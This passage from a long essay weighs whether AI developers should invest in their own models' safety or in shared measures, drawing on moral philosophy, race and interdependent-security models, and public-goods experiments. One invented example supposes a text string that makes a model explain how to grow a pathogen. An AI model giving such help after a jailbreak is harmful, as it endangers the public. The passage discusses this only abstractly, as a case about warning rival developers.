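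Because there are so few developers, each also has more influence over shared measures than a citizen who writes to her representative as one of millions. If one of five leading companies refuses to join a safety standard, the standard may well collapse. A developer therefore has stronger reasons than a driver both to make its own systems safe and to support shared risk reduction, so the climate debate cannot settle which should come first. That debate is more useful for the reasons its participants have developed for contributing at all.

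### Whether one contribution matters

Derek Parfit gave the classic examples in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, many torturers each turn a dial that slightly increases the current running through a victim. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but together the turns cause agony. It seems absurd to say that nobody has done wrong. The example stipulates that no two adjacent settings feel different. As Vance (2025) points out, someone who replies that there must be thresholds, so that the victim notices nothing for four turns and feels more pain at the fifth, is changing the example.

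In *Do I Make a Difference?*, which he describes as a long reaction to Parfit's chapter, Kagan (2011) thinks that real cases do have thresholds. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) summarises the reasoning with the example of buying a chicken. If a shop orders *N* more chickens each time it has sold *N*, a customer has a 1/*N* chance of triggering an order for *N* birds. The customer will probably change nothing but has a small chance of a large effect, so the expected effect of buying one is 1/*N* × *N*, or one chicken.

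Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, reject this defence and several others, and maintain that a person may emit a reasonable amount of greenhouse gas just for enjoyment. *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) replies that large amounts are made up of small ones. If a large collection of molecules does harm and a small enough one does not, some addition along the way must have made a difference. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, challenges the calculation on different grounds, arguing that a customer's expected effect can be far below the average effect per customer if, for instance, waste and spare stock in the supply chain absorb small changes in demand.

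Budolfson's doubt has less force when there are only five parties. In the earlier example, five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 9.6%. Suppose one of them can spend a year's safety budget either on halving its own risk or on joining a common standard. Halving its own risk lowers the total to about 8.7%. The standard would halve the risk from all five, lowering the total to about 4.9%, but it takes effect only if at least four of them join. Joining is the better use of the money if it raises the chance that the standard takes effect by more than about 20 percentage points.

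The developer's joining changes the outcome when exactly three of the other four join. If each of them joins independently with a probability of 0.7, the chance of this is 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3, or about 41%, and the developer should join. If the probability is only 0.2, the chance falls to 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8, or about 2.6%, and it should work on its own model. This calculation gives neither kind of risk extra weight. The developer's choice should depend on what its rivals are likely to do, which it can partly find out by asking them.

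Some shared measures may have no threshold at which one more contribution makes the difference. A shared collection of incident reports grows slightly more useful with each report, and perhaps no single report changes what anyone does. Julia Nefsky doubts that every such case has a threshold, and argues that a person can help to bring about an outcome without making the difference. In Cripps's summary of Nefsky's account, a person has a reason to contribute as long as it is uncertain whether the good outcome will come about, the outcome depends partly on whether enough people contribute in the same way, and it is uncertain whether enough of them will. A developer deciding whether to report a near miss meets all three conditions. But the account supplies only a reason to contribute, and a company has reasons of this kind to support far more projects than it could staff.

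Parfit also showed how people can overrate the value of joining a joint effort. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four rescuers standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. If I am one of the four, my share of the credit seems to be 25 lives. But a fifth person is ready to take my place, and I could save ten other people elsewhere by myself, so I should go and save the ten. By the same reasoning, a developer need not send its best engineers to a standards committee that already has enough good ones.

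### Whether rivals can have a duty to organise

Rival developers may be jointly at fault for failing to protect the public, even though they have no common management that could decide to do it. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of strangers can be morally responsible for failing to act. In her view, they are at fault if it is obvious what they should do together and they don't do it. They can still be at fault when it isn't obvious, for not forming a group that could decide.

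In *Acts, Omissions, Emissions*, Cullity (2015) describes eight bystanders on a beach who could save a drowning man by rowing out in a lifeboat, but who fail to talk to one another and never launch it. They ought to have formed a crew, and anyone who could have helped bring that about and did not has acted wrongly, even though the bystanders performed no joint action, negligent or otherwise.

Stephanie Collins holds that only agents can have duties to act and that an unorganised group is not an agent, so the duty falls entirely on the individual members. Each member can have a duty to take steps towards forming an organised body, which then acquires the duty to deal with the danger. For developers, Held's view and Collins's lead to much the same conduct. Under both, each company should propose meetings, respond to its rivals' proposals and help to set up a body that can make decisions for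 them. These steps are easier for five companies that have legal departments and can contact one another than for strangers on a beach, although competition law limits what the companies may agree on.

A duty to organise is also less demanding than it sounds. Collins requires group members to take steps towards organising, and a developer that makes proposals to its rivals has done so, even if none of them replies. This doesn't discharge the duty permanently, because the rivals may respond later.

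### Free riding

Once a common effort exists, a developer that stays out of it may also wrong the companies that take part. Cullity gives the example of a village that digs a well. A man who leaves the digging to his neighbours and then takes the water acts unfairly, even if there is plenty for everyone, because he relies on their willingness to contribute while exempting himself. A developer that reads its rivals' incident reports but never files its own is in the same position.

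Cullity adds a condition, which most writers on free riding accept, that refusing to pay is unfair only if one benefits by more than one is asked to pay. In the testing programme described earlier, each $3 million contribution brings every company $1 million of benefit. If a developer's four rivals all contribute, it would receive $5 million of benefit for its own $3 million, so it is free riding if it keeps its money. If only two of them contribute, it would receive $3 million for its $3 million, so they cannot complain that it is exploiting them by refusing to pay.

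The free-riding objection concerns only benefits to the companies, but the people in danger can also object. If seven people row a lifeboat to a drowning man and an eighth walks away, the man may survive and the rowers may hardly notice the extra work. Cullity thinks the eighth person has still done wrong. Either she doesn't care whether the man lives, or she does care and is unfairly leaving it to others to save him. Similarly, a developer that expects to lose slightly by joining a common measure can stay out without exploiting its rivals and still be open to the criticism that it is indifferent to the people in danger or unfairly leaves their protection to others.

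Both complaints apply only if there is a shared effort to join. Cullity denies that a single rower must get into the lifeboat alone and row in a circle. For a developer, this might mean that it need not follow a standard alone if the standard does nothing unless others follow it too. But Cullity adds that if many boats are needed and there are volunteers for only one, she should join that crew. Two developers that test each other's models are like that crew. They reduce the danger from the other three developers but don't remove it, and the lack of a global agreement does not excuse a third company from joining them if it could do so with little sacrifice.

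### Speeding up a race

The duties described so far are mostly duties to help. But a developer that announces an early release may push its rivals to cut their own tests, as in the race that Askell and her colleagues described. Its duties to shared protection therefore include a negative duty not to add to the danger from other developers' models.

Broome lists seven features that together convince him that harm from emissions is unjust, and most of them also apply to AI development. The harm results from something people do, it is serious, they do it knowingly, they do not compensate the victims, and they act mostly for their own benefit. It is also largely one-sided. Drivers in a traffic jam delay one another about equally, so none of them treats the others unjustly, but the rich harm the poor and the unborn far more than the poor and the unborn harm the rich. Developers put pressure on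 one another, much as drivers delay one another, but the public bears the risk without putting similar pressure on developers. Broome's last feature is that people could easily avoid the harm. Developers have their strongest defence here, because a company that slows down may lose customers, and with them its influence over how others build AI.

A developer could also object that its rivals choose for themselves how long to test. Cullity discusses a similar case, in which background noise makes aggressive people somewhat more likely to turn violent, so anyone who adds to the noise has a tiny chance of triggering an assault. Hardly anyone thinks it wrong to make ordinary noise, partly because the attacker contributes far more to the assault than the noise-maker does. Emissions are different because they can contribute to a hurricane without anyone else doing wrong. The race between developers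 resembles the noise in this respect, because a rival's managers have to decide to cut the tests. But a developer can foresee its rivals' reaction far better than a noisy person can foresee a fight, and the expected harm is much greater. The developer is therefore less responsible for this harm than for damage by its own model, but more responsible than for a danger it merely failed to prevent.

A developer might try to make up for the pressure it creates, as Broome's emitter makes up for her flights, by releasing early but lending 20 engineers to a joint testing programme. Some of Broome's critics say that an emitter who pays for offsets may harm one set of people and spare another, and so fail to do what she owes to those she harms. This objection matters less in a shared catastrophe, where the early release endangers the same people whom the joint programme protects. Measurement is a greater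 difficulty, because nobody can say how many weeks of testing an announcement removed at four other companies, and the developer would be judging for itself whether it had done enough. Broome similarly prefers avoiding emissions to compensating for them because no emitter knows how much harm she has done.

### "Others will do it anyway"

Developers often say that the race would continue without them. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in 1975. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bowl, each plainly harms someone. But if they each take one bean from every bowl instead, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anybody, and the villagers go just as hungry. Glover thought it absurd that the bandits could become innocent by dividing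 the beans differently.

A contributor who would be replaced raises a slightly different problem from one whose contribution is small. Cullity imagines a gang that drags a man into a building to assault him and asks someone to guard the door. No police come, so the lookout never has to shout a warning, and someone else would have taken the job if he had refused. The victim can still ask him why he joined in. Sinnott-Armstrong offers an opposing case in which everyone at an airport is talking so loudly that some passengers will miss their flights. He thinks one more person may talk loudly too, because the harm will happen anyway. Unlike the lookout, who helps the gang do what it set out to do, the airport talker shares no purpose with the crowd.

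A developer in a race is seldom like either of them. It doesn't aim at catastrophe, but unlike the person at the airport, it would usually change something by withdrawing or delaying. Suppose that if it holds back its model, a rival will release a similar one two months later. The excuse then covers the danger from that date onwards, but the developer remains answerable for two months of avoidable danger. If its own release would also make the rival release sooner, it must answer for that too. The excuse works fully only when someone else would have done the same thing, just as dangerously, at the same time.

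### "Others are not doing their share"

Liam Murphy has given the best-known defence of a related excuse. He argues, most fully in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), that it is unfair to ask more of a person than she would have to do if everyone did their part. Suppose a joint testing programme costs $15 million, five developers ought to pay $3 million each, and two refuse. According to Murphy, the other three still owe $3 million each but need not pay $5 million each to make up the difference.

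His critics hold that one must make up for what others fail to do. Cripps endorses Anja Karnein's argument that other people's failures can change what a person has to do, but not the limit on how much she may have to sacrifice. Up to that limit, she may have to do more because others do less. Cullity's remarks on swimmers support a similar view. A lone swimmer should go to the limit of his safe capacity to save someone from drowning. If twenty swimmers could carry out the rescue in relays, each should be willing to go to that same limit, and none may stop just because he has done a twentieth of the work.

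The critics have the better case when lives are at stake and the extra cost is small. The people a $2 million contribution would protect have little reason to care which company should have paid it. Murphy is right that the three developers have been treated unfairly, but their complaint is against the two that refused. Cripps also warns against permanently excusing those who refuse. Those who cover the shortfall should keep pressing the others to join, or look for ways to make them bear a fair share of the burden.

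In any case, Murphy's principle is a poor excuse for doing nothing. It caps each developer's contribution at $3 million, and reduces it to zero only if the money would achieve nothing without the missing $6 million. The principle also applies only to duties to help, so a developer cannot infer from two rivals' neglect that it may endanger the public. A competitor-contingent commitment is a safety promise that applies only if rivals are behind or take comparable precautions. When such a promise concerns the developer's own models, it therefore needs a defence other than Murphy's principle.

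### A weakness that rivals probably share

Suppose a developer discovers that a short string of text makes its model explain how to grow a pathogen, despite its safety training. The model is already on sale, and a successor with the same weakness is due in six weeks. Four rivals train their models in similar ways, and each has an 80% chance of having the weakness too. Suppose also that every affected model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe that would kill a million people. (These figures are invented.) The expected deaths per year are then 100 from the developer's own model and 4 × 0.8 × 100 = 320 from its rivals' models.

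If the developer repairs its model silently, it removes the 100 and leaves the 320. The repair may even increase the 320, because attackers could work out the weakness by comparing the model's behaviour before and after.

Warning the rivals delays the developer's own work very little. Suppose that writing the warning delays the developer's own three-week repair by two days, and that the warning leads to repairs that prevent 240 of the 320 expected deaths. If the developer finishes its own repair before sending the warning, the rivals' models stay exposed for about 21 days longer, which adds 240 × 21/365, or about 14 expected deaths. Sending it at once adds 100 × 2/365, or about 0.5. To justify waiting, the developer would have to count a death caused by its own model about 25 times as heavily as one caused by a rival's. When the delay is this small, the sufficiency claim fails, and so does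 the priority claim if it means that every task on the company's own model comes first. The weighting claim can still hold with a weight of 2 or 5, but it doesn't change what the developer should do. The risk of a leak is a reason to leave the string out of the warning and describe only the weakness, but it is hardly a reason to send no warning.

Helping the rivals with their repairs demands more of the developer. Suppose that some rivals lack the staff, and that the developer could prevent the remaining 80 expected deaths by lending them, for three weeks, the ten engineers who are repairing its own model. Those engineers can prevent 100 by staying where they are, so the priority claim holds even if the developer gives its own risks no extra weight. If lending them would prevent 150 deaths instead, a developer that counted all deaths equally would lend the engineers first, while one that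 gave its own risks a weight above 1.5 would keep them. The weighting claim therefore affects the decision only when lending the engineers would prevent more deaths than keeping them. Either way, the engineers finish their own repair after three weeks, and the developer could then lend them without leaving its own model exposed, so the sufficiency claim fails again.

Holding back the successor until every rival has repaired its model is likely to cost the most. The successor is already repaired, so the delay protects people only if the launch would help attackers find the weakness in other models or push rivals to rush out models that still have it. Suppose the launch would double the danger from the unrepaired models, adding 80 expected deaths a year, or about 1.5 a week. If each week of delay costs the developer $10 million, it pays about $6.5 million for each death it prevents. United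 States agencies value a prevented death at somewhat more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the developer should wait. If each week costs $100 million, it pays about $65 million per death and has a serious case for launching, though a weaker one than a bystander would have, because its own launch would add to the danger.

Waiting for every rival would also let the slowest one block the launch, and a rival could profit by never making the repair. A delay with a fixed end, say four weeks after the warning, avoids this. The priority claim is irrelevant to the decision because a delay costs the developer only revenue and takes nothing away from work on its own models. The sufficiency claim also fails here, even when the developer may launch, because a developer that only repairs its own model has not done its part to protect the public from its rivals' models. It has done its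 part, and may launch, once it has also warned its rivals, offered them help and waited a reasonable time.

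## Formal models of private and shared protection

For the shared weakness, a developer could compare its options by the number of deaths each would be expected to prevent. To make the same comparison for catastrophic risk in general, it needs to know how the developers' separate risks combine and how its rivals will respond to what it does.

### Four developers and their combined risk

The earlier calculation for five equally risky developers extends to developers with unequal risks. If developer *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of causing a shared catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all developers. The formula assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one developer's failure does not change the probability that another's model will fail.

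Take four developers with risks of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% (the figures are invented). The total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 17.05%. Now compare three projects of equal cost:

- The safest developer removes the risk from its own model entirely, and the total falls by 0.84 percentage points.
- A common measure cuts every developer's risk by a tenth, and the total falls by 1.62 points.
- The riskiest developer halves its own risk, and the total falls by 4.61 points.

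At equal cost, then, the safest developer does nearly twice as much good through the common measure as by making its own model perfect. The riskiest does almost three times as much good by halving its own risk as by paying for the common measure. The other two fall in between:

| Developer's own risk | Fall in the total if it removed all of that risk | Share of its own risk it must remove to match the common measure |
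|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.84 points | Cannot match it |
| 2% | 1.69 points | 96% |
| 5% | 4.37 points | 37% |
| 10% | 9.22 points | 18% |

This reasoning gives every developer's risk equal weight. When the risks are small, the total is close to their sum, so removing a percentage point of risk from one model lowers the total by about as much as removing a point from another. The riskiest developer should work on its own model because most of the risk comes from that model.

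Unequal costs can reverse either conclusion. If the common measure costs more than about 1.9 times as much as perfecting the safest model, the safest developer gets more protection per dollar by perfecting its own model. If halving the largest risk costs more than about 2.8 times as much as the common measure, the riskiest developer should pay for the common measure. In practice, cost differences probably support both original conclusions, because a developer at 1% risk has presumably made the cheap repairs already, while one at 10% may still have some left.

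A harder problem is that each of the four developers might think it is the safest. If the developer with a 10% risk believes its risk is 1%, it will join the common measure, thinking this is the right choice, and forgo a much larger reduction in the risk from its own systems. Independent estimates of each developer's risk would help it choose and let outsiders see whether it has chosen well.

The results also depend on the assumption that the developers' failures are independent. Suppose attackers have a 0.8% chance of discovering a flaw present in all four models, any one of which would then be enough to cause the catastrophe, and each developer's individual risk is unchanged. The total risk is now 15.02%, lower than before because some of the failures coincide. If the safest developer makes its own model perfect, the total falls by only 0.17 percentage points, because attackers who know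 the flaw can still use one of the other three. Jointly repairing the flaw in all four models lowers the total by 0.69 percentage points, about four times as much. The more the developers' weaknesses overlap, the less a careful developer can reduce the total risk by working alone.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Protection from a shared catastrophe is a public good, which means that everyone enjoys it whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of such a good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that this is only one possibility. Sometimes the smallest contribution sets the amount available to everyone, and sometimes the largest does. All three rules have counterparts in AI safety:

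- **Sum.** Four developers send 9, 9, 9 and 3 incident reports to a shared collection, which then holds 30.
- **Weakest link.** All four models could help someone make a pathogen, and their safeguards would hold up a determined attacker for 9, 9, 9 and 3 weeks. An attacker who can choose among them picks the last, so the public has 3 weeks of protection.
- **Best shot.** Four teams look for a way to detect deception in a model, and anyone can copy a published method. If their methods catch 90%, 90%, 90% and 30% of cases and add nothing to one another, everyone can have 90%.

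In the weakest-link case, a developer that strengthens its safeguards from 9 weeks to 10 adds no public protection. It would add a week by helping the fourth developer get from 3 weeks to 4, and the fourth developer would add the same by improving its own model. The priority claim therefore suits the fourth developer but fits the other three poorly. Under best shot, the team most likely to improve on the best method should do the research and publish it, and the others can usually do something more useful than repeat it. Under the sum rule, it makes no difference who contributes, except that some can do so using fewer resources.

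The weakest-link and best-shot rules also give developers different incentives. Under the weakest-link rule, a developer can't leave protection to the others, because if it lowers its safeguards below theirs, everyone's protection falls. Under best shot, it can do nothing and still use the best method anyone else finds. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) therefore expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot.

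The formula for the four developers is close to the sum rule, which suits accidents because each model can fail by itself. It suits deliberate misuse less well. If an attacker always tries the easiest model, and could succeed with another model only if he could also succeed with that one, the total risk equals the largest of the four risks, 10%. The safest developer then can't lower the total even by eliminating its own model's risk. The common measure lowers the total by 1 point, and the riskiest developer lowers it by 5 points if it halves its own risk. Its risk then equals that of the 5% developer, and neither can lower the total further unless the other also reduces its risk.

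### How one firm's carelessness weakens another's reasons for care

The discussion so far has not considered developers' willingness to pay. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) asked when a firm that cares only about its own losses would protect itself if part of the danger came from other firms. Their main example was an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but can still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. They say this is how Pan Am lost flight 103 in 1988.

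In the version with two firms, each can pay *c* to remove the chance *p* that it causes a disaster on its own premises. A disaster costs the firm *L*. If the other firm is unprotected, it inflicts a disaster on this one with probability *q*. A firm can suffer the loss only once. Its expected costs are:

| | Other firm invests | Other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm invests | *c* | *c* + *qL* |
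| This firm does not | *pL* | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* |

If the other firm invests, investing is cheaper when *c* < *pL*. If the other firm does not, investing is cheaper when *c* + *qL* < *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*, which simplifies to *c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. The second condition is stricter because a firm's own investment does not prevent a loss that spreads from the other firm.

Kunreuther and Heal give an example with *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 95. A firm will pay up to 100 for protection if the other firm is protected, but only up to 80 if the other firm isn't. If both invest, each pays 95. If neither invests, each expects to lose 280, and a firm that starts investing alone raises its expected cost to 295. Both investing and neither investing are therefore Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice. The second is far worse for both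 firms.

Here, each firm wants to invest once it is confident that the other will, so credible assurance may be enough to get both to invest, without fines. In the joint testing programme described earlier, by contrast, a developer saved money by not contributing, whatever the others did, so a promise from its rivals gave it no financial reason to pay.

When a catastrophe is shared, the problem gets worse as the number of firms grows. In the airline case, a dangerous bag moves on to only one other airline, so the most that an airline will pay for screening hardly changes, from 80 to about 82, when there are ten unprotected airlines instead of two. A shared catastrophe reaches every developer. If *k* rivals are unprotected and each has the same chance *p* of causing it, a developer escapes harm from all of them with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, and own-system safety pays only if *c* < *p*(1 −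 *p*)*ᵏL*. With *p* at 10% and *L* at $1 billion, the limit on *c* is $100 million when no rival is unprotected and about $66 million when four are. The limit approaches zero as the number of unprotected rivals grows. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal 2003), the published version of the paper, also notes this possibility for some situations.

When firms' protection costs differ, one firm's investment can lead others to invest. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out when a change by some firms tips the rest into a different equilibrium. Suppose protection would cost five developers $65 million, $72 million, $80 million, $88 million and $95 million. The first invests even if nobody else does, because its cost is just below the $66 million limit. The second then has only three unprotected rivals, which raises its limit to about $73 million, so it invests too.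 The third, fourth and fifth follow for the same reason. If the first developer's cost is $70 million instead, all five may stay unprotected, and each then expects to lose about $410 million. A $5 million grant to the first developer would bring its cost back down to $65 million, and all five would then invest.

In this model, making its own system safe is one of the most effective ways a developer can contribute to shared protection, because it gives rivals a financial reason to protect themselves. Rivals have this reason only if they know the developer has secured its system.

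### Racing to be first

Skipping precautions may save a developer time as well as money. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

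A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all the teams choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

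1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ.
2. If it wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*, its AI is more likely to fail by ε, so it loses ε/*n*.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and five teams choose *s* = 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60% with five teams and to zero with two. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore recommended building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, all of which are shared measures. They also recommended research into kinds of AI where skipping precautions gains a team little.

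The model does not include a team that binds itself to complete safety before the race, but its assumptions imply what would happen. Suppose two teams compete with µ = 1 and *e* = 1. If one commits to *s* = 1 and its rival believes it, the rival's best reply is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it can now win two races in three without taking such large risks. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The committed team also does better by its own standard, since its chance of a safe victory rises from one in four to one in three. But once the rival has raised its safety, the committed team would gain by breaking its commitment, so the rival must be sure that it can't.

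Knowing more about teams' capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is zero when no team knows any team's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows everyone's. A team that discovers a close competitor has a reason to cut corners on safety. A developer that shares incident reports or test results should therefore consider how much they reveal about its progress, though Armstrong and colleagues found that full information can be safer than private information when enmity is low.

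### What makes cooperation pay

In the paper on cooperation discussed earlier, Askell and colleagues put the choice in a more general form. A company can cooperate, by keeping up its investment in safety, or defect, by letting it fall. Let *a* be its payoff if both companies cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability *t*, it should cooperate when

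*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b* > *tc* + (1 − *t*)*d*.

Each term in the inequality corresponds to one of the five factors that make cooperation more attractive: high trust (a larger *t*), shared upside (a larger *a*), low exposure (a larger *b*, so a company loses less if nobody reciprocates), low advantage (a smaller *c*, so it gains less by exploiting a careful rival) and shared downside (a smaller *d*).

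Suppose *a* = 10, *b* = 2, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4. A company should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If emergency help for careful companies raises *b* to 3, that threshold falls to about 33%. A fine that lowers *c* from 8 to 6 would alone have the same effect. But if *c* is 12, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so trust won't help unless the payoffs change. A developer should find out which of these situations it is in before it invests in meetings and mutual assurances.

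Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their model simplifies the problem. In practice, safety investment comes in degrees, a company may neglect it unintentionally, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement. They also noted that companies interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than a single-round model suggests.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) challenges their fifth factor, arguing that even a very large potential disaster need not deter companies from racing. If a company would lose *D* in a catastrophe whether it led or followed, and the catastrophe is equally likely either way, *D* cancels out and the company compares only the rewards of leading and following. The argument is sound if one company's restraint leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. If restraint lowers that chance from 10% to 8%, it reduces the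 company's expected loss by 0.02 × *D*, which outweighs the extra reward for leading when *D* is large enough. The argument is therefore strongest when there are many competitors, because a rival would quickly take the same risk.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously and watch each other as they go. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed, which is 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. The authors summarise the danger of racing in a single figure, the effective hazard, and find three cases:

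- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.
- Between that figure and (1 − *g*)α, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to keep pace together. But if its rival always races, a leader earns slightly less by slowing down than by racing (0.3396 compared with 0.3448 in the example), so it races. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. A developer that publishes safety methods may therefore make its rivals more willing to slow down, although the model takes the rate of safety progress as given and does not specify who funds it.

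Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. In the middle range of risk, restraint may collapse if the delay is too long, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a large lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, by contrast, information makes races more dangerous. The results differ because the teams in that model choose once and can't respond to what they learn, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that cheats. Openness about capabilities is therefore more likely to help when developers already have an understanding they could enforce.

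*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all three have at stake, but each counts only its own third of the risk, and arriving earlier improves its chance of a commercial prize. When they race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research. They go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

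If only one of them adopts the slow pace, the other two reduce their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Unilateral restraint thus achieves about 27% of what the common rule would. This is much less encouraging than the result when one of two racing teams binds itself to complete safety, partly because the careful developer here leaves two rivals who are still racing each other.

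Extra safety work runs into a similar problem. When all three developers raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, each responds by going faster, and research rises to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would be 4% with the same safety work and a common rule on speed. In this model, own-system safety and common measures do more together than either does alone, because a limit on speed stops developers from using their safety gains to go faster.

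The exact percentages are not very reliable. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend 50% on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is set at 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the direction of the result stays the same but the gain is much smaller.

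These models can also make the conflict between private and shared protection look more rigid than it is. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers a single developer that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The developer lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, without delaying any advance in capability, by moving computing power from customers to safety early. Customers lose about 11.5% of the service they would have received during the period. A developer that says it can't both run its own tests and support a common measure has usually assumed that its safety budget is fixed.

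### From predictions to duties

Most of these models predict what a company will do if it pursues its own interest. Whether it may do so is a separate question, which the models help answer mainly by showing how much a duty to invest in protection would cost the company. In the luggage example, a firm that invests alone expects to pay 295 instead of 280. It has no selfish reason to do this, but it would sacrifice only 15, about 5% of what it already expects to lose, and many moral views would require that much to protect other people. If investing alone doubled the firm's losses, it would have a better excuse for not investing, though the equilibrium would be the same.

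Models of self-interest also leave out negative externalities, since the *L* in Kunreuther and Heal's condition is only the firm's own loss. If a developer stands to lose $1 billion and the public another $1 trillion, a $150 million precaution that removes a 10% risk would cost the developer more than the $100 million it saves in expected losses, but it would clearly be worth taking once the public's losses are counted. Gan likewise sets the common rule without counting losses outside the three companies, so a rule designed to protect everyone could be stricter.

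The four-developer calculation doesn't assume self-interest, since its only goal is to lower the total risk. But it counts risk from every model equally, contrary to the weighting claim. If the safest developer gives risk from its own model a weight of *w*, perfecting that model scores 0.84*w*. The common measure scores about 0.08*w* for the risk it removes from the developer's own model, plus 1.54 for the risk it removes from the other models. The developer should choose its own model when *w* is more than about 2. Whether the right weight is above or below that figure depends on the moral arguments. Payoff tables also can't settle whether it would be unfair to ask a developer to contribute while its rivals refuse.

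A company's view of its duties can also change the models' predictions. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit so they can examine the worst case, but say they don't find that assumption plausible. They warn that it can be self-fulfilling. A manager who believes that a model of racing describes her rivals will expect them to defect. By the inequality above, she then has less reason to cooperate, and rivals who see this have less reason to trust her.

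## Experiments on private and shared protection

Researchers have tested choices like these by giving people money that they could lose to a shared danger. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put players in groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. Otherwise, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

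A player who paid €2 every round kept €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, each player could expect to keep €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. The groups therefore had a strong financial reason to reach the target at 90%, no clear reason at 50%, and a reason to ignore it at 10%. Most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even at 90%, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), which repeats the 90% version of the experiment.

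These players had no way to protect themselves alone, and many groups failed even when every member would have gained from success. A developer may therefore reasonably doubt whether its rivals will contribute to a common measure. Talking may help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that groups in a similar game did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Committed free riders ignored the messages, but willing contributors were more likely to keep contributing when the fund was behind.

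### Paying extra to go it alone

Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, came closer to a developer's choice by also offering players private protection. They compare the players to villagers who expect a flood and can build either one dam around the village or separate dams around their own houses.

The 160 participants played in groups of four. Each player received 10 points a round for ten rounds, and divided them between a private pool, a public pool and savings. If the public pool reached 160 points, all four players kept their savings, including any who had paid nothing. A player whose private pool reached its own target kept her savings whatever happened to the others. Anyone with neither kind of protection lost everything. Gross and De Dreu varied the private target from 80 points down to 40:

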